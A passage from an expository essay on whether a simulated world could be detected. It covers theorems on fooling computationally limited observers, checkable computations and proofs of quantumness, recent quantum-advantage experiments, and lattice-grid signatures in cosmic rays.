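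A civilisation that takes the hypothesis seriously does face this risk, but the risk isn't specific to simulations. A planet-sized computer that forecasts the weather or searches for prime numbers could burden the host just as much. To be safe, a civilisation would have to give up very large computers, and Harris gives no reason to expect nearly all civilisations to do that.

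## Theorems on fooling an observer with limited computing power

An appearance-only host has to give answers that its inhabitants can't tell from real ones with the computing power they have. Since the 1980s, researchers in cryptography and in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, have proved theorems about this kind of deception. Some are surprisingly favourable to the simulators, but they describe idealised observers, and a simulated scientist can do things that most of those observers can't.

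### What counts as indistinguishable

A distinguisher is any test that receives either the real thing or an imitation and outputs "accept" or "reject". Neither answer is the right one. The test works if it accepts the two at different rates, and its advantage is the size of the difference:

|Pr[accepts the real thing] − Pr[accepts the imitation]|.

An imitation is computationally indistinguishable from the real thing if no test within a stated limit on computing power has an advantage greater than some small number *ε*. A test with advantage *ε*, shown one or the other with equal probability, identifies it correctly with probability ½ + *ε*/2. An advantage of 0.01 means a test is right 50.5% of the time, which was the average score of the reviewers who judged the biomedical images.

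Theorists usually state the limit on the observer's computing power as a circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to carry out the test. An observer without such a limit could often detect an imitation that fools everyone else. Theorists call the program that produces the imitation with little computation a "simulator", but the term here is "imitation program", because in this report the simulators are the people who run the host.

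### Random detail from a short key

Much of the fine detail in matter, such as the positions of impurities in a crystal, looks random. A planet has far too many such details for a host to flip a coin for each one in advance and store the results in a table. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) shows how a short secret key can replace the whole table.

The method needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from the product without a quantum computer. A one-way function is enough to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from random. Suppose a generator turns 256 bits into 512. To find the entry at some address in the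 table, the host runs the generator on the key and reads the first binary digit of the address. It keeps the left half of the output if the digit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It then repeats the process on that half with the next digit, until the address runs out. The last 256 bits it keeps are the entry.

A 160-bit address can number every cubic nanometre of the Earth. The full table would take about 4 × 10⁵⁰ bits, thousands of times more than Sandberg's Jupiter-sized computer could store, but the host never writes it out. When the scientist puts her flake of silicon under the microscope, the host looks up only the 200,000 cubic nanometres inside it. If each run of the generator takes 1,000 operations, a figure chosen for illustration, the whole flake takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, compared with 10²⁵ to follow its atoms for one second. Silicon atoms sit in a regular lattice, so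 the host needs the random bits only for the irregularities. For example, it could read each entry as a number and place an impurity wherever it falls in the lowest thousandth of the range.

If she looks again a year later, she will see the same impurities, because the same key and coordinates produce them. Her colleague's half of the flake will match too, as long as the coordinates are fixed to the silicon rather than to the room. She can also choose where to look next based on what she has already seen, because the theorem covers any efficient test, including those that select entries based on earlier results.

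The standard proof replaces the pseudorandom strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time. If a test with *q* questions could tell the finished tree from a random table with advantage *a*, at least one replacement would produce a detectable change, and the test could be adapted to break the generator with an advantage of at least *a*/(160*q*). The tree is therefore hard to tell from a random table if the generator is good enough.

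The observer can have far more computing power than the host spends on the deception and still be fooled. The host runs the generator 160 times per entry. An observer who knew the method could try every one of the roughly 10⁷⁷ keys, but even a planet-sized computer like the one Bostrom describes, testing one key per operation, would need about 4 × 10²⁷ years.

Fixed impurities are an easy case, though. If the scientist heats the flake, the impurities drift and the host has to track them. The entries are also independent of one another, so they won't reliably form a crack that runs through many neighbouring cells or add up to an exact total. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) fixes totals with a method that goes back to Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim. Suppose a manufacturer's records give the exact number of impurities in a wafer. The host uses the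 key to split that number randomly between the wafer's two halves, then splits each half's share between its quarters, and so on. It only has to compute the splits that lead to the cell under the microscope.

### Imitating a process that isn't random

Whether a seed germinates depends on its genes and soil. A host would like to answer such questions believably without simulating the biochemistry. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* that a fairly small program can do this for any process, if the observers' tests are limited. Theorists call the result the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma.

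Let *x* be a description of a seed and its surroundings, and let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the seed germinates and −1 if it doesn't. The function *g* can be as complicated as you like. Choose a family of tests *f*, each of which gives every description a number between −1 and 1, and a tolerance *ε*. Then some imitation program *h* satisfies

|average of *f*(*x*)*g*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x*)*h*(*x*)| ≤ *ε*

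for every test in the family, where the averages are over randomly chosen seeds.

One of the paper's two proofs builds *h* by correcting mistakes. It starts with *h* = 0 for every seed, which means even odds of germination. Each step then uses a test *f* that reveals a mistake in *h*. If thick-coated seeds germinate noticeably more often than *h* predicts, for example, the step adds *ε* to *h* for all of them. In general, it replaces *h* with *h* + *εf*, or with *h* − *εf* if the mistake goes the other way, and sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below −1 to −1. The steps repeat until no test in the family reveals a noticeable mistake.

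The process has to stop because each correction reduces the average of (*g* − *h*)², which is at most 1 at the start. Adding *εf* lowers this average by 2*ε* times the average of *f* × (*g* − *h*) and raises it by at most *ε*². The average of *f* × (*g* − *h*) is more than *ε* whenever the test succeeds, so each correction reduces the average of (*g* − *h*)² by at least *ε*² overall, and there can be no more than 1/*ε*² corrections. (Cutting off the extreme values requires a slightly different measure of error, but the limit stays the same.) With *ε* = 0.01, the process stops within 10,000 corrections, so the finished program runs up to 10,000 tests on a seed and adds up the results. If each test takes a million operations, the program needs up to about 10 billion operations per seed, however complicated the biochemistry is.

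The program can still be badly wrong about individual seeds. Suppose half of them are certain to germinate and the other half are certain not to, but no test within the inhabitants' computing limits can distinguish the two groups. The program can then assign every seed a 50% chance of germinating, and the host can choose each outcome at random. The inhabitants would conclude that germination is a matter of chance, and no analysis they had the computing power to run would show them otherwise.

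Trevisan and colleagues also proved a limit on how small the program can be. For any size *s*, there is some process that no program of size *s* can imitate without being detected by a test only moderately larger than *s*. They choose a function that every program of size *s* gets wrong almost as often as guessing would, but that a somewhat larger program can compute exactly. The larger program serves as the test by comparing its own answers with the ones it receives. So a simulator who relies on this lemma generally needs at least roughly as much computation per answer as the observer spends checking it.

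### Observers who can question the imitation

An observer may also be able to inspect the imitation program. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) study programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. The program gives each patient a probability, and a coin flip weighted by that probability determines the imitation outcome. A medical board then receives patients' files with either real or imitation outcomes and tries to tell which it has. The program passes if no test available to the board has an advantage greater than *ε*.

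The required size of the program depends on what else the board can see. In the table, *s* is the size of the board's tests, *q* is the number of times each test can query the program, *d* is the number of bits that describe a patient, and *c* is a constant that can differ from row to row.

| What the board can see | Size of a program that passes |
|---|---|
| Patients and outcomes | *c* × *s*/*ε*² |
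| The predicted probabilities for those patients as well | *c* × *s*/*ε*² |
| The program's predictions for any patients the board chooses | *s* × *q*^(*c*/*ε*²) |
| The program's code (for tests of polynomial size) | *d*^(2^(*c*/*ε*²)) |

Dwork and colleagues build these programs by repeated auditing, much as in the regularity lemma. Whenever a test finds a flaw in the current program, they use the test to correct it. If the test makes *q* queries to the program, the corrected version must contain *q* copies of the old one, so each correction multiplies the size by about *q*. With two queries, *ε* = 0.1 and the constants set to 1, the program could grow to about 10³⁰ times the size of the tests, compared with 100 times if the tests made no queries.

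They also give evidence that some of this growth is unavoidable. Their argument uses a sequence of problems, each harder than the last, where anyone who can get answers to one problem can solve the next with little extra work. Their example is counting the groups of *k* points in a network that are all connected to one another. A test can check the program's answer for groups of ten by asking the program about groups of nine, so the test never has to do a hard count itself. If counting such groups is as hard as most experts believe, no small program can imitate certain processes, even when all the tests are quick. This doesn't carry over exactly to a simulated world, because the medical board can question the program while looking at outcomes that may be real, whereas an inhabitant has only one world to question. But an inhabitant who can check the world's answers against one another is in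 a much stronger position than one who only watches.

Another result in the paper favours the simulators. New instruments give observers richer descriptions, which can expose a program that used to pass. Dwork and colleagues show that the auditing can then continue from the existing program. They also show that, for questions of a fixed kind, only a limited number of new descriptions can each significantly improve the tests, so better instruments can't keep forcing large corrections indefinitely.

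### Programs that fool larger observers

If an imitation program generally has to be as large as the tests it fools, an observer can win by becoming larger. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, found a way around this. The current form of the theorem appears in their later paper, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, which replaces the first. For every function *g* that gives a yes-or-no answer to each *n*-bit input, every whole number *k* and every *ε* > 0, there is a size *s* between *n* and

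*n*^(*k*^(*c*/*ε*²))

and an imitation program of size at most *s* that every distinguisher of size up to *sᵏ* fails to expose with an advantage greater than *ε*. With *k* = 100, a program with a thousand gates would fool tests with up to 10³⁰⁰ gates.

This does not contradict the limit that Trevisan and colleagues proved, because the choices are made in a different order. Their counterexample fixes the size of the program first and then picks a process designed to defeat programs of that size. Here the process comes first, and the theorem guarantees only that some size in the range will work. Suppose a program of size *s* fails against a test of size *sᵏ*. Correcting it with that test produces a program of roughly size *sᵏ* and reduces its error by about *ε*². The error can fall by that much only about 1/*ε*² times, so repeated correction must reach a program that no test of the permitted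 size can catch. Dwork and Tankala note that this was already implicit in the work on outcome indistinguishability, for the case where the board can read the code.

The theorem's upper limit on the size of such a program can be too large to be practical. For *k* = 100 and *ε* = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give an illustrative limit of *n* to the power 10³⁰⁰. A table listing the right answer for every input would fool every observer, and it needs only about 2ⁿ entries. The theorem's limit is smaller than the table only when each input is longer than about 10³⁰³ bits, and Lloyd's estimate for all the matter and radiation in the visible universe was 10⁹⁰ bits. With *k* = 2, *ε* = 0.5 and the constant set to 1, the limit falls to *n*¹⁶, but an advantage of 0.5 lets the observer guess correctly three times out of four. The theorem shows that a larger observer doesn't automatically detect the simulation,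 but it gives little practical help in building one. Some processes may have much smaller programs than the theorem guarantees.

### Pseudorandom quantum states

Short keys can also be used to imitate quantum randomness. A pseudorandom state is one that a quantum computer can prepare efficiently from a secret key, and that no efficient quantum test can tell from a completely random state, even with many copies. Aaronson, Bouland and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Pseudoentanglement*, constructed such states with very little entanglement. Each state combines a secret subset of the *n*-bit strings, with a secret plus or minus sign on each string. For 1,000 qubits and a subset of 2⁴⁰ strings, the entanglement between the two halves is at most 40 bits, compared with nearly 500 for a random state. If the subset and signs are truly random, a test with 1,000 copies would have an advantage of about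 one in a million in telling the state from a completely random one. Using a pseudorandom subset and signs generated from a short key requires one-way functions that quantum computers can't reverse. In the words of *Spoofing Entanglement in Holography* (2024), entanglement in general can't be "felt" by processes with limited computing power. A classical host could write down the 1,000-qubit state with about 10¹² entries instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, although the list could grow quickly once the scientist began to manipulate the qubits. The method also works only for states that are supposed to look random, whereas most laboratories prepare particular states for which physicists can often predict what they should measure.

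### Applying the theorems to a simulated world

The regularity lemma proves that a good imitation program exists but does not give a practical way to find one. Every correction requires comparing the program with the truth, which the proof takes as given. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a similar procedure to show that a small circuit can produce convincing probabilities, but notes that the procedure "cannot be run" because each step needs answers that take exponential computation to obtain. As with learned emulators, the simulators would have to get those answers from their own world or from a detailed simulation of a sample of cases.

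They also need to find the test that exposes the current program. They can't feasibly try every test, because the number of different circuits with 1,000 gates has thousands of digits. Hu and colleagues prove that an imitation can be learned efficiently only if the tests are efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can find a successful test without trying them all. A superintelligent inhabitant might use tests that nobody knows how to search for.

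In most of the theorems about non-random processes, the observer sees randomly chosen cases, whereas scientists choose their experiments. Hu and colleagues show that imitation can be infeasible when the observer chooses. Suppose the real process is a particular enormous table, and each entry has a test that looks up only that entry. An imitation that passes all of these tests has to be almost a copy of the table, and no efficient program can learn to copy it. A pseudorandom function can still fool an observer who chooses the questions, because it only has to look like a typical random table rather than match a particular one.

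For simulated worlds, I think this distinction matters more than any of the formulas. Only inhabitants with accurate records of the real Earth could check whether the simulated hills match its actual ones. The rest can expect only believable hills, which the host can generate from a key. But they may have a theory of chemistry that predicts the results of experiments nobody has done yet. Wherever they have enough computing power to work out a prediction, the theory serves as a partial copy of the table, and the host's results have to match the prediction.

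Running many experiments also increases the computation the simulators need, even when the cases are random. Dwork and Tankala show that if an imitation has tolerance *δ* for a single case, a test of *m* independent cases together can have an advantage of up to 2*mδ*. Suppose a scientist analyses the results with a program that takes 10¹⁵ operations, and the simulators want to keep her advantage at or below 0.01. For one experiment, *δ* must be 0.005, which takes up to 40,000 corrections. Producing the result then takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 18 seconds on the supercomputer LineShine. For 1,000 experiments, *δ* must be 0.000005, and each result takes about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. LineShine would need nearly 600 years to produce all 1,000 results.

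That is four times as many operations per result as it takes to follow the atoms in the silicon flake for one second. For an object that small, it would be better to simulate the physics directly. The lemma's guarantee is useful only when the real process takes much more computation than the observer's tests, as it would for a whole glass of water. These figures are upper limits, and a program designed for a specific process could be far smaller.

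In the regularity lemma, the amount of computation needed to imitate a world depends on the observer and the tolerance, not on the world's complexity. This helps simulators whose inhabitants are pure sims, because the simulators always know how large the inhabitants' tests can be. An observer on separate hardware could keep adding processors, and the simulators would have to keep enlarging the imitation program.

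Another weakness of the results on pseudorandom functions and pseudorandom quantum states is that they assume one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. If one-way functions don't exist, then for every proposed way of generating texture from a key there is an efficient test that can expose it. Cryptographers have good reason to believe that they exist, mainly because many people have tried and failed to reverse the leading candidates.

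For random detail, the simulators may not need to rely on that belief. The host can use a true random source to generate the detail the first time somebody looks at a cubic nanometre of silicon, and store the result in case anyone looks again. If the detail is truly random in the real world, no observer can tell the difference, whatever its computing power. Storing these results takes more memory than storing a key, but the host only has to store them for places someone has examined.

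## Tests that force a simulator to do real computation

Bostrom makes an exception for devices that exploit unseen microscopic processes, which gives the inhabitants of a simulation a way to test it. They can check some of a computer's answers even though they can't see its electrons. A checkable computation is one whose answer is hard to find but easy for the observer to verify. A host that simulates only appearances must produce the right answer, because the observer could detect a believable but wrong one.

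### The accounting rule

Suppose a simulated machine answers a question in *N* operations, using the best method its owners know, and the owners then check the answer. The host has to show them an answer that passes. Unless it has a better method, finding one takes about *N* operations, whether or not it simulates the machine's electrons. So if the machine performs *N* checkable operations per second, the host must also perform about *N* operations per second.

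Simulators need only *N*/*k* operations if they know a method *k* times faster, and hardly any if they can falsify the check by altering the observer's memory or the calculator used for checking.

The owners need to check only a sample of the answers. If they check a random 1%, a host that fakes 1,000 answers has about one chance in 23,000 of escaping detection. But a host that can rerun events could fake every answer, then go back and compute the few that somebody checks. Strictly, then, *N* should count only the answers that people later check or use.

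The rule counts only the program's steps, not the physics of the chip. A cubic millimetre of silicon in a fast processor might perform 10¹⁴ operations per second, while tracking its atoms would take 5 × 10³⁷. A host can run the program correctly and skip nearly all of that work, so an ordinary computer never forces it to simulate matter faithfully.

### Factoring

A person can multiply two 135-digit prime numbers by hand with about 18,000 one-digit multiplications. Recovering the primes from the 270-digit product takes vastly more work with every published method for ordinary computers, and RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this difficulty. In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer used the company's AI model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), the engineer coordinated computing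 capacity and did not use a new algorithm. If our world is simulated, the computer running it had to find those factors too, because anyone could check them by multiplying.

For the best published method on ordinary computers, the usual estimate of the work needed to factor a number *n* is

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)) operations.

The formula leaves out factors that can change the result by a factor of about a thousand, but it shows how the amount of computation grows. The last column is based on Bostrom's planet-sized computer, which performs 10⁴² operations per second.

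| Number to factor | Operations | Time on LineShine | Time on the planet-sized host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 digits | 5 × 10²⁴ | 24 days | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds |
| 2,048 bits (617 digits) | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2 billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁷ seconds |
| 8,192 bits (about 2,466 digits) | 6 × 10⁶² | 8 × 10³⁶ years | 18 trillion years |

The planet-sized host could easily factor any number that the inhabitants' ordinary computers could. It could not factor the 8,192-bit number, but nobody inside the simulation would expect an ordinary computer to do that.

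An observer can multiply two secret primes and give only the product to a machine that supposedly can factor it, which sets a problem the observer couldn't solve itself. This test fails if the simulator can read the observer's mind and copy the primes. Flipping coins to choose the digits of the number to be factored is no safer. Eric Bach showed in the 1980s how to generate a random number together with its prime factors, so the simulator could do that first and then make the coins land to match.

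A better source for the number to be factored is the digits of π, starting at, say, the millionth, because the host then has no secret factors to read and no coin tosses to control. It must either factor the number or falsify the observer's check of the factors. The observer can make falsifying the check harder by using the factors in many other calculations.

### Hard to predict, hard to check

Many things take a lot of computation to predict but still make poor tests. By the cube rule for turbulence, simulating the air in a wind tunnel at a Reynolds number of 10⁶ takes a million times as much computation as simulating a briskly stirred cup of coffee. But a scientist watching smoke in the tunnel has no short calculation to tell the correct swirls from other plausible ones. She can check averages, how often gusts of each strength occur, and whether any air disappears. To check the exact pattern,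 she would have to repeat the whole calculation from impossibly precise starting measurements. If she measured one small region very densely, she could test whether the air there obeyed the equations of flow from moment to moment, but the host would then have to compute only that region.

Code-breaking has the same division. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the cipher AES. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the attackers' program and see whether it recovers keys. The AES attack is a subtle speed-up, which is much harder to confirm. Even with a computer-checked proof,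 human experts often have to check that it proves the right theorem.

### Interactive proofs

An observer can sometimes check an answer by questioning whoever supplied it, even when the answer is too long to check directly. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful prover.

Suppose the prover states that a polynomial *g* in 100 variables adds up to *S* over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The verifier can't do that sum, so it asks the prover to sum over the last 99 variables and send the resulting polynomial in the first variable. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to *S*. It then replaces the first variable with a random number and asks the prover to justify the resulting value in the same way. After 100 rounds, every variable has been replaced with a number,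 and the verifier only has to evaluate *g* once.

If *S* is wrong, the prover must send a false polynomial in each round until one matches the true polynomial at the verifier's random number. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If the verifier uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime and chooses from about 2 × 10¹⁸ numbers, the chance that a false *S* passes all 100 rounds is at most about 300 in 2 × 10¹⁸. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can use interactive proofs to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer takes.

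The verifier's random numbers must be unpredictable. A host that knows all 100 in advance can evaluate *g* at the final point, which takes little work, and then prepare false polynomials that pass every check. Interactive proofs give little protection to a pure sim, because the host computes all of its coin flips. They suit an observer on separate hardware with its own source of randomness.

### Proofs of quantumness

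A classical host could need far more computation to simulate a quantum computer than to simulate an ordinary computer, since imitating *n* qubits may take around 2ⁿ operations. The inhabitants then need a way to check its results without relying on a quantum computer they already trust.

A proof of quantumness is a test, using only classical messages, that a quantum computer can pass but a classical computer of limited power can't. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness* (2026) lists three main approaches: factoring large numbers, sampling from quantum circuits, and a protocol based on the learning-with-errors problem. A classical computer can efficiently check the factoring and learning-with-errors tests, but checking the sampling test usually takes exponential time.

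Learning with errors means solving a large set of linear equations after somebody has added a small random error to each. Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues (2018), in *A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness*, used it to build a function *f* that sends exactly two inputs, *x* and *x*′, to each output *y*. Computing *f* is easy, but finding both inputs for the same output is infeasible without a secret key called a trapdoor, which the verifier keeps. The test has four steps:

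1. The verifier sends the device a description of *f*.
2. The device applies *f* to a quantum combination of all inputs and measures the output. It gets some *y*, which it reports, and its qubits now hold a combination of only *x* and *x*′.
3. The verifier flips a coin. It then asks either for one of the inputs that lead to *y*, or for a string of bits *d* that marks an even number of the places where *x* and *x*′ differ.
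4. The device measures its qubits in one way to get an input, or in another way to get *d*. The verifier uses the trapdoor to find *x* and *x*′ and checks the reply.

For example, if *x* is 0110 and *x*′ is 1011, they differ in the first, second and fourth places. The string 1100 passes, because it marks two of those places, but 1000 fails.

Each measurement destroys the combination, so a quantum device can answer either question but not both. The owner of a classical device could ask both questions by saving its state after it reports *y*, asking for an input, then restoring the saved state and asking for *d*. Brakerski and colleagues prove that, if learning with errors is hard enough, no efficient device can produce a valid input and a valid *d* together much more than half the time.

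This limits how well a classical device can score. A device that passes the input question with probability *p* and the string question with probability *q* would pass both with probability at least *p* + *q* − 1. That can't be much more than ½, so the device's average score, (*p* + *q*)/2, can't be much more than ¾. A classical device can reach ¾ by choosing *x* first, computing *y* from it and guessing *d*. With this strategy, its chance of passing 100 rounds in a row is about 3 in 10 trillion.

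Brakerski and colleagues estimated that about 2,000 qubits would give 50 bits of security, meaning that a classical computer would need about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, operations to cheat. LineShine could do that many in half a millisecond. The planet-sized host performs about 2¹⁶⁴ operations in a year, so exposing it would take a test with well over 164 bits of security. Each additional bit doubles the work needed to cheat, while the work needed to pass with a quantum computer grows much more slowly.

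These figures assume the trapdoor stays secret. A host that can read the verifier's memory can use the trapdoor to answer both questions without any qubits. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) defines a version of the test that anyone can check without secret data, but whoever writes the challenge still uses random bits that such a host could read. The most robust test for a pure sim is probably to build a large quantum computer and use Shor's algorithm to factor an 8,192-bit number taken from π. By the estimate above, a classical host the size of a planet would need trillions of years to factor it.

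The host could also make every large quantum computer fail. The inhabitants would see their machines become too noisy beyond a certain size and would probably blame the engineering or conclude that quantum mechanics breaks down in large systems. They would have reason to suspect a simulation only if they knew such machines work in the real world.

### What experimenters have done

Nobody has run a full proof of quantumness on a machine large enough to outperform classical computers. Hangleiter (2026) says in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that the known cryptographic versions need resources comparable to those for factoring large numbers, which means thousands of error-corrected qubits and billions of gates. The next generation of machines should have about 100 such qubits and run up to a million operations. Theorists are trying to reduce the requirements. *Verifiable quantum advantage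 in extremely low depth* (2026), for instance, describes a test that has one challenge and one reply and needs only very short quantum circuits.

Most experiments so far have used random circuit sampling. The quantum computer runs a randomly chosen sequence of gates, and the experimenters measure its *n* qubits to get a string of *n* bits. Some strings are likelier than others, in a pattern that depends on the circuit. The score is

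2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the strings obtained) − 1,

which comes to about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and 0 for strings chosen at random. Working out the ideal probabilities means simulating the circuit, so checking takes at least as much computation as cheating.

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, used this method on a machine they didn't have to trust. They sent random 56-qubit circuits over the internet to a Quantinuum computer and asked for one bit string per circuit. They collected 30,010 strings at an average of 2.154 seconds each, while the Frontier supercomputer would have needed 100.3 seconds to simulate each circuit. They then checked 1,522 of the strings on several supercomputers running at a combined 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The strings scored 0.32, above the threshold of 0.3 they had set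 beforehand. They certified 71,313 bits of randomness, which the machine's operator could not have fixed in advance.

The guarantee covers only a cheat who mixes honest quantum sampling with the best known classical simulation. Such a cheat can do part of a simulation and get a proportional part of the score. Reaching a score of 0.3 by simulation alone, within the 2.2 seconds allowed per circuit, would take about 14 supercomputers like Frontier.

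That makes it a useful test of a company selling random numbers but a poor test of a host, because the time limit doesn't matter to a host that can pause the world between a question and its answer. Simulating all 30,010 circuits takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which the planet-sized host performs in less than a trillionth of a second. If the experiment took place in a simulation, the host also had to run the supercomputers that checked the strings, which took 1.4 × 10²³ operations. Faking every string would have taken only about 20 times as many operations as the inhabitants' own checks.

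Google's *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025) avoids some of this trouble by measuring a single number that another quantum computer can reproduce. The team ran a circuit forwards, disturbed some of the qubits, ran the circuit backwards, and repeated the sequence. They then measured how much of the disturbance showed up in a distant qubit. They reported that each 65-qubit circuit took 2.1 hours and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long. They tested the experiment's accuracy on circuits of up to 40 qubits, which an ordinary computer could simulate exactly in three hours, and extrapolated to the larger ones.

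Hangleiter explains that Google calls such a result "quantum-verifiable" because a second quantum computer could confirm it. Inside a simulation, though, the same host runs both machines, so it could invent a number for a circuit too large for anyone to simulate, store it, and return it when the second machine runs the same circuit. The inhabitants can make this harder by changing the circuit gradually. The Google team varied one setting of one gate in a 34-qubit circuit and saw the measured number rise and fall smoothly, in agreement with theory. To fake such results, the host would have to invent whole curves that are consistent with each other and match exact calculations wherever the inhabitants could do them.

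In a 2026 paper, a Quantinuum team reported running random circuits on 98 qubits, with lower error rates than in earlier experiments. No supercomputer can simulate these circuits by any known method. But at 16 bytes per amplitude, Sandberg's Jupiter-sized computer could store all the amplitudes for up to 149 qubits. A few dozen more low-error qubits could therefore bring a classical host of that size near its memory limit, unless the simulators had a method that needed less memory.

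IBM's experiment of July 2026 used circuits with built-in symmetries. An error usually breaks a symmetry, which a few simple measurements can detect, so checking for errors takes little computation. However, Hangleiter points out that anyone can easily make up data that pass these checks, so the checks convince only people who trust the experimenter. Classical computers soon matched the experiment, and IBM's team has since modified the circuits to defeat the classical method.

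Hangleiter still argues that quantum computers have outperformed classical ones, by the standard of evidence that physicists accept for the Higgs boson. That standard includes the assumption that "nature (or the experimentalist) is not actively trying to fool us". This is reasonable in a laboratory, but someone testing for a simulation can't assume it. Some tests don't need the assumption, but nobody has yet been able to run them at full size.

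### Bell tests

A Bell test rules out many classical explanations of an experiment, but even a small classical host computer can pass it. In one version, two distant laboratories each receive a random 0 or 1 and must reply with a 0 or 1 before any signal could travel between them. They win if their replies differ when both received a 1, or match otherwise. With classical equipment, they can win at most 75% of the time. If they share pairs of entangled particles, they can win about 85% of the time. Real experiments have beaten the 75% limit.

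The limit applies only to devices that can't communicate. A host keeps the state of both particles in one memory, as four amplitudes. It can read both questions, calculate the probability of each pair of replies, and choose a pair at random using those probabilities. The simulated speed of light doesn't restrict how data move inside the host. A Bell test would be a problem only for simulators who divided the world between computers that couldn't exchange data.

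### Quantum hosts and unproved hardness

A quantum host passes all of these tests. It can run the inhabitants' quantum circuits on its own qubits, with roughly one operation for each of theirs, plus error correction. The accounting rule still holds when applied to quantum operations. A successful test then sets a minimum for the host's power, and the inhabitants can raise that minimum by building larger machines, but they can't show in this way that there is no host.

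Even the minimum depends on unproved assumptions, such as that factoring or learning with errors is hard for classical computers. If P equals NP, which would mean that every answer that is easy to check is also fairly easy to find, the checkable computations these tests need do not exist.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The research did not break 2,048-bit RSA, according to a Financial Times report summarised in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

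Separate results concern lattices, which are regular arrays of points in many dimensions and are closely related to learning with errors. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which is added to make encryption more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack beats older methods only for lattices far larger than those in use. A group of cryptographers reports in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the company found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

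That is good news for Brakerski and colleagues' test, which uses unstructured learning with errors. A quantum attack wouldn't help a classical host pass the test anyway, although it would undermine the method's use for certifying random numbers. But CIRG also mentions new classical attacks on structured lattices, slightly faster than exponential, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time.

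Anthropic and OpenAI note that the weaknesses they found "have always existed". Simulators with a longer history of mathematics than ours could have known about these weaknesses from the start, along with others we have not found. They could then pass a test built on the affected algorithms with far less computation than its designers intended, and the inhabitants would see only a correct answer.

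## Searches for signs of a simulation in nature

Simulators who save computation by approximating the physics may leave errors that their inhabitants can measure. Physicists have looked mainly for errors that a grid would cause. They study very high-energy particles because these have the shortest wavelengths, which a grid distorts the most.

### What a cubic grid would do

Beane, Davoudi and Savage based their test on lattice QCD in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012, journal version 2014). This standard method uses a grid of points in space and time to calculate the strong force, which binds quarks into protons. Today's grids are only a few times wider than a proton. For a region of width *L* and grid spacing *b*, the computation grows roughly as *L*⁵/*b*⁶, so halving the spacing takes about 64 times as much work. Beane and colleagues supposed that our universe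 is an early simulation of this kind, run on a cubic grid with the simplest method.

The shortest wave that fits on a grid alternates between up and down at neighbouring points, so its wavelength is two spacings. In quantum mechanics a shorter wavelength means more momentum, so the grid limits the momentum along each axis. In units where *ħ* and the speed of light are 1, a photon with momentum *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ along the three axes has an energy *E* given by

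sinh²(*bE*/2) = sin²(*bk*₁/2) + sin²(*bk*₂/2) + sin²(*bk*₃/2).

For long waves, this reduces to the ordinary rule that energy equals momentum, whatever the direction. For short waves, the energy also depends on direction. Each term on the right is at most 1. For a photon moving along one axis, only one term is nonzero, which caps its energy at 1.76/*b*. For a photon moving along the cube's diagonal, all three terms are nonzero, and the cap is 2.63/*b*. As far as anyone can tell, real space has no such special directions.

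Cosmic rays, which are mostly atomic nuclei from space, limit how coarse the grid can be. Protons above a certain energy lose energy on the way here by colliding with the faint microwave light left over from the Big Bang, so very few arrive above that energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts this cutoff at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, while Beane and colleagues give 6 × 10²⁰. They use a round 10²⁰, or 10¹¹ GeV (billion electronvolts), for their bound. A grid with spacing *b* would impose its own cutoff near 1/*b*, so if *b* were much larger than 10⁻¹¹ per GeV, the most energetic cosmic rays could not exist. This spacing is 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, about a trillionth of the width of a proton.

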